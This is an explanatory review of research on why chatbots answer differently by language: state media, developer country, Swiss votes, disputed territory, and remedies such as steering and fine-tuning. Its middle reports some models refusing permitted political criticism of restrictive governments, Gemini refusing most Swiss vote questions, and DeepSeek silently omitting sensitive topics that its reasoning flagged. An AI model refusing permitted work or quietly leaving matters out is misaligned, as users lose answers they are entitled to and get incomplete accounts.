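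Of the six studies, only the Llama 2 experiment shows that state media can cause more favourable answers. The comparisons of Chinese and English answers are also experiments, but the researchers changed the language of the question, so the results show that language matters but not why. The dataset search and the phrase test make state media a plausible reason. To confirm it, researchers would have to train two versions of a commercial model, one without the official text, and measure how much of the gap between Chinese and English answers disappears.

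State control of the press can influence chatbots' answers even if nobody intends it to. The researchers found no evidence that AI companies wanted to please these governments, or that the governments had chatbots in mind when they controlled the press. Governments that know about the effect now have a reason to publish with chatbots in mind.

### State media among the cited sources

Chatbots that search the web can also find state media directly. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined which of a country's own news outlets AI systems cited for users in that country. State-controlled outlets received 16.7 percent of these citations when the question was in the country's own language, compared with 6.0 percent when it was in English.

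The study also compared citations with web traffic. In the national language, state-controlled outlets received 1.01 times the share of citations that their traffic would predict, while commercial outlets with similar traffic received 0.61 times theirs. The ratio of the two, about 1.65, reflects a shortage of citations to commercial outlets rather than a preference for state media, which the systems cited almost exactly in proportion to their traffic. Paywalls and blocks against AI crawlers might explain some of this shortage, because a government that wants to spread its message has little reason to charge for it.

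An answer can cite an outlet without adopting its view. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* tested the answers themselves by having models retrieve articles from state media, and found that this made answers differ more between languages. The effect was especially strong with outlets aimed at foreign audiences. A government that publishes in several languages can tailor its account to each, and a system that favors sources in the query language will show users the version written for speakers of that language.

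### Does the developer's country matter more?

DeepSeek's answers suggest that the company behind a model can matter as much as the language of the question. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) measured both effects in two American and two Chinese models. They took 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. They asked each model for letters, reports, novel plots and other texts on these issues, using 36,000 requests split evenly between English and Chinese. Another model classified each text as supportive, neutral or critical, or as a refusal. The table shows the share of texts that were mostly or entirely critical.

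| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 33.4% | 17.9% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | 39.7% | 32.6% | 17.8% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 34.1% | 14.8% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen-3 (China) | 27.1% | 10.8% | 19.0% | 30.4% |

All four models were less critical on Chinese issues when they wrote in Chinese. Lim and Röttger also conclude that requests in Chinese make models less favourable to the United States, but in these totals that is true only of the Chinese models, while the American models became slightly less critical. However, answers were classified by their stance on the issue as worded, and supporting some issues on the American list, such as closer ties between China and Russia, doesn't mean supporting the United States.

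The researchers compared the two effects using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, whose square root Durmus and colleagues used for survey answers. Changing the language had a somewhat larger effect overall (an average divergence of 0.066) than changing the developer's country (0.056), but the developer's country mattered more on many American issues, such as US influence in Latin America.

The effects of language and of a company's location are hard to separate, because location affects which languages a company trains its model on. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of YandexGPT, a Russian model that supports only Russian and English. Russian text may have more influence on it than on a model built for many languages. Local law can also affect a model's answers. *Political censorship in large language models originating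 from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) distinguishes between biases that a model learns from its training text and restrictions that a government imposes. China requires AI companies to restrict politically sensitive content, so a Chinese model might avoid a topic even if its training text covered it well.

A developer's nationality doesn't predict every answer. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked four models in March 2025 to rate world leaders and countries. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, especially in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. But it rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi, and in English it gave its highest country ratings to Taiwan and Japan. The French model Mistral did not particularly favor Macron. When DeepSeek rated Xi, the reasoning it wrote before its answer often mentioned avoiding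 sensitive topics such as Taiwan and Xinjiang. The answer then left those topics out without saying so.

American companies' models can also reproduce foreign restrictions. Osmonbekov describes how the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, tested ten models from American and Chinese companies. The testers, who were in Australia, asked for political criticism of various governments. The models refused 34 percent of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of those about five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write all five protest flyers requested about Xi but wrote all five about Donald Trump. The testers changed the country in the request, not the language, so asking in English doesn't necessarily avoid these limits. The limits aren't inevitable, since Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests.

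### Eleven models in sixteen languages

Most of these studies cover a single country or compare one language with English. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, including democracy, environmental policies and public transport. For each topic in each language, every model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten in response to a neutral request.

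The researchers trained a simple classifier on the passages' embeddings to tell those in favour from those against. They then used it to score each neutral passage between −1 (like the case against) and +1 (like the case in favour). They call the average score the neutral point. If it is higher in Thai than in English, the model's supposedly neutral Thai text is closer to its own case in favour.

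They then calculated how much of the variation in these scores was associated with the language, the topic and the model. The language row includes the interaction between language and topic, meaning shifts that occur in a given language on only some topics.

| Source of variation | Share of systematic variance | Share of all variance |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 62% | 7.4% |
| Topic | 26% | 3.1% |
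| Model | 12% | 1.4% |
| Differences between passages in the same combination | – | 88.0% |

Language explains about five times as much variance as the choice of model, but both fall within the 12 percent that is systematic. The other 88 percent is variation among passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic. Each passage came from a different prompt, which might ask for an editorial or a news article, focus on a different aspect of the topic, or say "regarding" instead of "about". For someone who asks a single question, this variation matters more than the language, since its standard deviation is about 3.4 times as large (√(88 / 7.4)).

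The language effect can still matter, because differences in wording partly cancel out over many users, while a shift that comes with the language doesn't. Some of the 88 percent is probably also measurement error, because the classifier's scores for single passages correlated only weakly with human ratings, at 0.31 to 0.37, though the averages for whole topics agreed much better.

The translations are a bigger weakness. Claude Opus 4.7 translated each short phrase in the prompts only once, and all 11 models received the same translations. If the Thai phrase for "regarding" sounded slightly approving, every model might lean the same way in Thai. Shared wording could therefore explain some of the agreement between models, in which the average of ten models predicted the results of the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61.

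As a check, Amayuelas and colleagues swapped one word for another with a similar meaning. This moved the neutral point by 0.163 on average, compared with 0.284 for a change of language and 0.085 for a change of model. A synonym therefore had more than half as much effect as a change of language. A second, independent translation would be a better test.

The method can also miss the kind of slant that Waight and colleagues found. Suppose that on a scale from 0 (hostile to a government) to 10 (devoted to it), a model's English passages average 2 for the case against, 5 for the neutral text and 8 for the case in favour. In another language, they average 5, 7 and 9. The neutral text is two points friendlier in the second language, but it is still exactly halfway between the two cases, so the method would find no shift. *Clash of Languages* compares a model's neutral text only with the model's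 own cases for and against, and a censored press can make all three friendlier to the government.

### Swiss voters and the German–French divide

The Swiss government explains each national vote in booklets written in German, French, Italian and Romansh, so researchers do not need to translate anything. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* gave models summaries from these booklets and asked them to vote Yes or No on 48 real proposals from 2021 to 2026. Agreement across the four languages was highest for GPT-5.4, at 97.9 percent, and lowest for Mistral, at 50.0 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 93.8 percent and Llama 4 Maverick 58.3 percent. Llama voted Yes on 94 percent of the proposals in Italian but 54 percent in French.

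On this test, the choice of model matters enormously, while in *Clash of Languages* it matters less than language. The results are compatible because the Swiss models received the relevant facts with the question and answered only Yes or No. A model that writes a report on immigration from memory also has to choose the facts, which creates many more chances to favour one side.

A high consistency score doesn't always reflect a settled political judgement. Grok 4.20 voted the same way in all languages on 83.3 percent of the proposals, but it voted No on about nine in ten of them. Random answers with the same share of No votes in each language would still have agreed across all languages on about 61 percent. GPT-5.4 split its votes almost evenly, so chance explains much less of its consistency. But its German answers also matched the real outcome on 97.9 percent of the votes, and a model that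 had memorised the results would give the same answer in every language.

Swiss voting also allows a direct test of whether models reflect the politics of a language's speakers when asked in that language. German- and French-speaking Swiss have long voted differently on welfare, the army and relations with the European Union. If asking in French brought models closer to French-speaking Swiss views, they should change their votes between German and French mainly on proposals where German- and French-speaking cantons disagreed. The study found no such relationship (ρ = −0.23, p = 0.11), although with only 48 votes it could have missed a modest one. Amayuelas and colleagues likewise found that differences between their 16 languages matched known differences in cultural values no better than chance.

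Answers in Chinese shift predictably towards the state's account, whereas in Switzerland, which has a free press in every language, the changes look more like instability in the weaker models. Neither pattern supports the idea that asking in the local language reveals what local people think.

### Why closed questions and free writing can disagree

Closed questions can hide large differences between languages and exaggerate tiny ones, because they record only whether a model supports a proposal, not how strongly. For example, a model might vote Yes whenever its support is above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. If its support is 90 in German and 60 in French, it votes Yes in both languages, although its essays on the proposal might sound quite different. It would vote differently in the two languages if its support were 51 in German and 49 in French, even though the essays would be nearly identical.

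When a model writes an argument before choosing an answer, the argument becomes part of its input and can also change its choice. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. In English, the only language in which they tried this, making the models write freely before choosing an option systematically changed their positions. Positions also varied with the language in multiple-choice tests in 14 languages, but the researchers interpret this as drift in the measurement rather than a distinct outlook for each culture.

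A closed test can assign a political position to a model that has none. If a small model always picks the first option and the researchers vary the order of the options, its answers average out to the exact centre of the Political Compass. The model then appears moderate, although its answers don't depend on what the questions ask.

Models' political leanings also vary with how specific the question is. In the Swiss study, models also answered a questionnaire about general policy proposals, in German only. On this questionnaire they agreed most with left-wing parties, but on the actual votes most models agreed more with parties nearer the centre. Both tests used closed answers, so the format alone can't explain the difference. The study suggests that models agree more readily with progressive principles than with specific laws that have costs. Grok and Mistral rejected most proposals from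 both the left and the right.

More context can also determine whether a model answers at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer for 98 percent of the Swiss votes when given a short German summary, but for only 13 percent when given the full text. With short summaries in Romansh, it refused 54 percent of the time. A comparison that leaves out refusals would not show that German speakers got almost no answers with the short summaries.

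### Whose territory is it?

*This Land is Your, My Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2024), cited by Amayuelas and colleagues, found that language models changed their multiple-choice answers about disputed territories when the language of the question changed.

Crimea, which Russia seized from Ukraine in 2014, is a good example. In March of that year, the UN General Assembly voted 100 to 11 to affirm Ukraine's territorial integrity. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* notes that Russian media stress who controls territory in the war, while Ukrainian media stress whose territory it is under international law. If a multiple-choice question asks only whether Crimea "belongs to" Russia or Ukraine, a model might take the phrase to mean control when asked in Russian and legal status when asked in Ukrainian. Either answer would leave out the distinction between control and legal status,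 which the reader needs.

A free-form answer can explain that Russia took control of Crimea in 2014 and claims it as its own, but that most governments regard it as part of Ukraine. This explanation is true in Russian, Ukrainian and English, and it doesn't treat the two claims as equally well founded in law.

Models can still differ between languages when they are free to write at any length. In Lim and Röttger's tests, which allowed this, American policy on Taiwan and American involvement in the South China Sea were among the five US-related issues on which DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3 each differed most between English and Chinese. China's control over Tibet was among their top five China-related issues. None of the three was in the top five for GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.3, but the rankings only compare issues within each model, so they don't show that the American models were consistent on them.

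Asking a question in English doesn't reliably keep a government's version of events out of the answer either. NewsGuard found that Microsoft's Copilot repeated a false claim that eight million people in Taiwan had signed an online petition to impeach their president. Copilot's source was AmigoNews, an English-language site in a network of 13 fake news sites. According to Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference, employees of Chinese state media run the network.

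## Ways to reduce the bias and what they cost

Asking in another language only replaces one selection of sources with another. Users can do better by rewording a question or asking it several times. Developers can also change which pages a system fetches, how the model uses them and what it learns in training.

### Naming the country

The simplest remedy is to tell the model which country the question is about. In tests by Veselovsky and colleagues, adding the sentence "I live in Turkey" raised one model's share of Turkish answers from 56 to 91 percent.

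Researchers have also tried this on questions about values. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao and colleagues told OpenAI's models to answer as citizens of a particular country. According to the review *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Mitigating Cultural Bias Against Arabs and Muslims* (2025), this brought the answers of GPT-4 and its successors closer to survey results for 71 to 81 percent of countries and territories, but did not help for the rest.

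Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the work with five open models. Like Tao and colleagues, they used ten survey questions on subjects such as happiness, trust and national pride to place each country on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. They put each model's answers on the same map and measured the straight-line distance:

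distance = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

Suppose a country is at (−1, −1) and a model's usual answers put the model at (2, 1), a distance of √13, or 3.6. If telling the model "You are a citizen of [country]" moves it to (0, 0), the distance falls to √2, or 1.4. Eren and colleagues found that naming the country had a consistent effect on the open models too. They then used software to try many wordings and keep the one with the smallest distance. That wording beat the handwritten sentence in most of their tests. A wording tuned to ten survey questions may do little for other requests, and the researchers call for tests on tasks such as writing summaries.

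Each country is a single point on this map, so a model with a perfect score matches the average citizen but doesn't represent citizens who disagree. Naming the country also makes answers more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 stories from each of 24 prompts. When they named the country, the average similarity between stories rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B, though only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. An AI judge also rated the stories as more stereotyped when the country was named.

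People don't usually say where they live, but they often mention details that suggest it. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested whether models use such hints. In one conversation, a user mentions buying a thermometer from Fnac, a French retailer, and later asks for the temperature shown in a picture, so the answer should be in Celsius. When asked to name the user's country, the best models in each family were right about 80 percent of the time with one hint and almost always with two. But they were much worse at choosing the right units, including currency, for the same user.

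Instructing the model to work out the user's background before answering closed most of the gap in larger models and less of it in small ones. This takes some extra computation, and it can go wrong for people with ties to two countries. Miao and colleagues chose units because a country has an official set of them. Guessing a user's religion or politics from a shop's name would be much riskier.

A user can also ask for the main views on a question and who holds each of them. This directly addresses the problem of presenting one view as the truth, but Eren and colleagues score answers by how well they fit one country, so we can't tell from their results how well it works. The model also has to supply the views itself, and it may leave out those that are rare in English.

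### Asking in several languages

Asking the same question in several languages can bring up views that a single answer leaves out. For example, somebody could ask in English, Portuguese and French who made the first aeroplane flight.

1. Put the question in each language in a new conversation, so that one answer can't influence the next, and ask for sources.
2. Translate the answers and split them into separate claims, merging any that are the same.
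3. Note who holds each claim and what the evidence for it is.
4. Write one answer that names the holders, and use it in every language.

If the English answer names the Wright brothers, the Portuguese one Santos-Dumont and the French one Clément Ader, the notes might look like this:

| Claim | Found in | Who holds it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Wrights flew first, in 1903 | English | Most historians | Witnesses and a photograph |
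| Santos-Dumont flew first, in 1906 | Portuguese | Many Brazilians | He took off on wheels, without a rail, and officials watched |
| Ader flew in 1897 | French | Ader and his admirers | The French war ministry's report contradicts it |

The combined answer could then read: "Most historians credit the Wright brothers, who made controlled, powered flights in 1903. Many Brazilians credit Alberto Santos-Dumont, because his 1906 aeroplane took off on its own wheels, while the Wrights' started from a rail. Clément Ader said he had flown in 1897, but a French war ministry report contradicted him."

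Counting the languages would have produced a three-way tie. The third step stops Ader's claim from getting the same standing as the Wrights'.

The choice of languages matters as much as the procedure. With Russian in place of French, the table might include Alexander Mozhaysky, whom Soviet books credited with a flight in the 1880s. German might add Gustav Weißkopf, a Bavarian emigrant whose supporters say he flew in Connecticut in 1901. Anyone who picks three languages has given every other language a weight of zero. In the notation used earlier for the reference distribution, with w for the weight of a language and s for the share of its pages that contain a view:

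r(v) = sum over languages of w(L) × s(v, L)

In the example of 1,000 pages about Buddhism, 10 percent of the English pages, 50 percent of the Chinese and 80 percent of the Vietnamese mentioned ritual. Equal weights then give a different standard for each choice of languages:

| Languages asked | Share that mentions ritual |
|---|---|
| English and Chinese | 30% |
| English and Vietnamese | 45% |
| Chinese and Vietnamese | 65% |
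| All three | 47% |

No choice of languages is neutral, but some are easier to defend. For the question of who invented the aeroplane, it makes sense to ask in the languages of the countries whose inventors have a claim, and for a border dispute, in the languages of both sides. This requires some knowledge of the subject, which the user lacks. If one of the languages is spoken mainly in a country with a censored press, the answer may contain the government's account, which is worth including with attribution to the government.

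The method also fails when a model gives its default view in every language, as ChatGPT did with liberalism in 2023. Three identical answers may look like agreement between three cultures when they are the same answer translated. Asking for sources in each language helps distinguish the two cases.

### Fetching pages in other languages

A search system can do part of this work automatically. Ki and colleagues list several earlier approaches, including translating the question before searching, controlling the mix of languages in the results, and correcting the relevance scores.

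One possible correction is to subtract the average score for a page's language from the page's own score. In the earlier example of the Hindi festival, at the highest setting for language, the Hindi page that gave the date scored 0.50 and the English page about food scored 0.80. Suppose that Hindi pages average 0.30 for this question and English pages average 0.75. After the subtraction, the Hindi page scores 0.20 and the English page 0.05, so the Hindi page ranks first. The drawback is that a mediocre page can rise to the top merely because the other pages in its language are worse.

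Even when a search fetches the right page, the model may favour another page in the language of the question, as in the WALDO tests with two conflicting articles. Better search can't fix that. When Ki and colleagues added four web pages to the two articles, models generally found the correct fact less often, apparently because they had more candidates to sort through.

Some systems translate all the fetched pages into one language before the model reads them. This should hide from the model whether a page was written in the language of the question. In tests by Pei and colleagues, a Mandarin translation helped models use Cantonese passages. When two pages give different dates, translation doesn't show which is right. If the system also drops the name of the original source, the reader loses the best clue to why the dates differ.

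### Showing readers what English Wikipedia leaves out

Wang and colleagues built WikiGap, a Chrome extension that leaves the English Wikipedia article unchanged but underlines sentences where the French, Russian or Chinese edition contains additional facts. Clicking an underlined sentence opens a panel that shows the extra fact in English, the language it came from, and a link to the original sentence.

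To find these facts, a language model splits both articles into short statements. For each foreign statement, the software looks up the three English statements closest in meaning, and the model checks whether the foreign statement follows from any of them. If not, the software counts it as missing from the English article.

Twenty-one people tested WikiGap on articles about five dishes, such as paella and Wiener schnitzel. Each answered ten questions about one dish using the extension and ten about another using ordinary Wikipedia, where they could open the other language editions and have the browser translate them.

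| Measure | Ordinary Wikipedia | WikiGap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 73% | 91% |
| Average time | 20.8 minutes | 12.4 minutes |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 48.2 | 82.5 |

These gains are probably larger than readers would see in normal use, because the researchers wrote the questions from facts that WikiGap displayed. The extension shows at most ten facts per language. For Wiener schnitzel, it showed 30 of the 147 statements that the software found missing from the English article, so a reader with a question about the other 117 would get no help. Eight of the participants were also students on the course where the project began.

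The software checks whether a statement is missing, but not whether it is true. In one of the paper's examples, the dish became a favourite of the Empress Cixi in the 18th century, according to the French article on Peking duck, but Cixi was born in 1835. The label and the link at least let a reader see that the claim comes from one edition and check it there.

WikiGap made people aware of differences between Wikipedia's language editions that they hadn't suspected. One participant had assumed that everything in the English edition would also appear in the others. The effect on trust was mixed. Two participants said they trusted Wikipedia less afterwards, and one of them planned to rely more on AI chatbots because those "have all the information in one place", although chatbots' answers can also depend on the language of the question.

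### Training a model not to favour the language of the question

Ki and colleagues tried two ways to weaken the preference for sources in the language of the question. Both require access to a model's parameters, so the researchers tested them only on the three small open models.

The lighter method switches off some of the model's attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next step. The researchers estimated how much each head contributed to each article's answer, and looked for heads whose contribution shifted towards the article in the question's language. They then replaced the output of the eight strongest heads, out of 1,024 in Llama-3.1 8B, with zeros.

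The more demanding method is fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples of the desired behaviour. The researchers kept the original parameters fixed and trained a small set of additional ones. In the more effective version, they rewarded the correct fact in both languages and penalised the false one. The table shows the gap between languages in percentage points. It covers only questions where a model had shown the preference, so the starting values differ from those given earlier.

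| Model | Unchanged | Eight heads switched off | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 63.0 | 56.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 59.0 | 54.3 | 1.4 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 58.8 | 55.7 | 0.9 |

Switching off the heads narrowed the gap by 4.8 points on average, compared with 1.3 points for eight heads chosen at random. These heads therefore contribute to the preference, but most of it must come from elsewhere in the model. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap by up to 61.5 points, from 63.0 to 1.5. The paper's summary gives this as 61.5 percent, but it is a reduction of about 98 percent. After training, Llama's English answers contained the correct fact 84 percent of the time, up from 16 percent.

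This result is less useful than it looks. To write the training examples, the researchers had to know which article was right, and in a real disagreement, nobody may know that. The false fact was also always in the English article. A model could score very well by learning to reject the English article's version, and would then repeat an outdated Korean page in both languages. The researchers got similar results when the false fact was in the Korean article, but their description suggests that they also retrained the models, which could then have learned the opposite rule.

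The training also teaches the model to pick one version. Ki and colleagues themselves write that a system should point out a conflict it can't resolve, but neither method makes it do so.

### Steering a model while it answers

Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal state while it generates an answer. Researchers usually make the vector by running the model on two sets of texts, such as questions with and without the user's country, and subtracting the average state for the second set from the average for the first. Adding the vector while the model answers a new question should have some of the effect of naming the country.

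Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, compared steering with simpler ways of getting Gemma 3 12B to answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Manev chose facts with several acceptable answers, such as the nationality of a person with two passports, and measured the distance between the model's English answers and its answers in the other language. Manev built the steering vectors from pairs of answers to such questions, one preferred in English and one in the other language. A further test used 50 everyday situations per language, each with an option typical of the target country and one typical of English-speaking countries.

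| Method | Distance from Bulgarian answers, in one version of the test | Choices typical of the target country, average of three languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.583 | 32.7% |
| Instruction to take the perspective of such a person | 0.490 | 86.0% |
| Steering | 0.504 | 33.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the same pairs of answers | 0.501 | 32.7% |

Steering, fine-tuning and the instruction all shifted answers about the disputed facts by similar amounts, but only the instruction affected the everyday choices. Steering also damaged answers that needed no correction. One of the Bulgarian vectors moved answers away from the expected ones for 182 ordinary subjects and towards them for only 36. Fine-tuning and the instruction caused very little damage of this kind.

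However, a score of 86 percent isn't clearly a success, because the test rewards typical answers and many Germans don't behave typically. The result does show that the model had learned a good deal about the other countries but didn't use it when asked in English, which agrees with the earlier findings about unused local knowledge.

Veselovsky and colleagues got better results with vectors made from questions with and without the country's name. These vectors worked across tasks. For example, one made from questions about first names also improved answers about cities. Stories written with steering were as varied as those written when the prompt named no country, and less stereotyped than those written when it did. Manev's vectors may not have worked for customs because they came from a narrow set of disputed facts, but the two studies also used different models and tests.

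Han and colleagues used steering to repair the losses caused by methods that align a model's languages. They added a vector towards English in layer 20 of Gemma's 48, where it helped most with academic questions, and a vector towards local answers in layer 28, where it interfered least. Together the vectors improved both academic and local answers and reduced the choice of British and American answers by up to 4 percent. But even the version of Gemma with no extra training still chose British and American answers about 30 percent of the time when they were available. The models whose languages were most strongly aligned recovered least, so some of their local knowledge may have been permanently lost.

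### Rewarding the answer that most languages give

Resck and colleagues trained models to give the same answer in eight languages. They asked a model the same multiple-choice question about everyday life in all eight. If one answer was more common than any other and came up in at least two languages, they trained the model to prefer it in every language.

The winning answer doesn't need a majority. If a model answers a question about breakfast with cereal in three languages, rice in two, bread in two and soup in one, cereal wins with three votes out of eight. The training then pushes the model towards answering cereal in the other five languages.

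The method increased agreement on the κ scale described earlier, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Qwen 2.5 3B, from 0.41 to 0.48 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.58 to 0.66 for Gemma 2 27B. It also helped when the researchers told the models the user's nationality, which is the situation they intended it for. A British user who asks in Spanish about literature has good reason to expect the same answer as in English.

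But a model's answers can be consistent across languages and still not suit the user, as when it gives a Mexican user the American answer in all eight languages. After training, the share of Llama's answers that fitted the stated nationality fell from 49.9 to 43.1 percent, and its score on a test of cultural knowledge fell from 69.8 to 62.0 percent for the countries in the training data. The losses were small or absent in the other two models, and a softer voting rule recovered most of Llama's losses.

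Another risk was that the winning answers would be American. They did lean that way, and the American share of the targets was up to 4.1 percentage points higher than its share of the original answers. The trained models did not reproduce this lean, and no country's share of their answers changed by more than 1.2 points. Resck and colleagues still warn that somebody could use the same method to impose one culture's answers on every language. They recommend the method only where the user's stated identity makes clear which culture is meant, and advise developers to check whose answers a model gives before release.

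### Changing the training text

All of these methods correct a model after its main training. Developers could also change what it learns from in the first place.

In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained small models from scratch on English-language news, with the web address, country and continent of origin in front of each article. With these labels, a model can learn that the school year starts in September in one country and in a different month elsewhere. They also trained control models on the same articles without the labels.

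The researchers then asked questions whose answers differ between two countries, changing only the country named in front of the question. They counted how often the model's preference moved towards the right answer for both countries. In models with 3 billion parameters, this happened for 24.1 percent of the pairs with labelled training and 21.4 percent without, compared with 7.8 and 6.0 percent in models with 1 billion. The labels take little extra work because they already exist in the data, but even the larger models trained with them failed on three quarters of the pairs. Users whose country isn't given to the system get no benefit in this test, because the two questions are identical without it.

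Other developers have changed the mix of languages in the training data. Apertus, the Swiss model, was trained on a more balanced mix than Llama 2, and English is less dominant in its internal vectors. That comparison covers only the vectors, so it doesn't show whether Apertus would describe a Korean breakfast to somebody who asks in Korean, or give a fuller account of liberalism than a model trained mostly on English.

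The earlier breakfast example suggests what a better balance might do. With half of the English weight carrying over, cereal had 82 percent of the weight in Japanese answers. With 600 English passages and 400 Japanese ones instead of 900 and 100, its share would fall to 300 / 700, or 43 percent. Rice would become the more likely answer in Japanese, while cereal would remain more likely in English. That is a good outcome for breakfast, but if the passages were about who invented the radio, Russian readers would hear more about Popov while English readers would hear no more about him than before.

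### Should answers agree or adapt?

Most of these remedies either make the languages agree or adapt the answer to a country, and each can undo the work of the other. In the tests by Han and colleagues, the method with the largest loss on everyday local questions, 3.4 points, raised accuracy on academic questions by 1.9 points. If p is the share of academic questions among everything users ask, the overall change is:

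change = 1.9p − 3.4(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 3.4 / 5.3, or 64 percent. A service that mostly helps students with science would gain from the method, while one that mostly answers questions about daily life would lose. The calculation counts all mistakes equally, although a wrong emergency number is worse than a wrong date in a chemistry quiz.

For contested questions, neither training a model to agree across languages nor adapting it to each language is good enough. If a model answers "Popov" in Russian and "Marconi" in English, Italian and German, training it to agree would probably make it answer "Marconi" in Russian too, because that is already its answer in the other three languages. Adapting it to each language would leave the answers as they are, and with either approach each reader would see only one name. On political subjects, adaptation can also bring back the official wording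 that Waight and colleagues traced in Chinese training text.

An answer that names both men and explains the dispute could be the same in every language without leaving out anyone's view. To train a model to answer this way, developers need examples that attribute their claims. The multiple-choice questions used by Resck and colleagues don't allow attribution, and the fine-tuning by Ki and colleagues rewards a single fact. Someone would have to write these examples and check them in every language, which would take far more work than counting votes.

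When the answer to a question depends on local rules, developers could start by rewarding models for saying which country they are describing. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how well models answer people's requests for information, includes a criterion of this kind. An answer loses the mark if it relies on American agencies, dollar amounts or licences when nothing in the question points to the United States. It keeps the mark if it states prominently that the information is American or tells the reader to check the local rules. A reader in Kenya then knows that the answer may not apply, but still has to find the Kenyan rule elsewhere. The criterion also covers only American defaults, so an answer that wrongly assumed the reader was in Britain would keep the mark.
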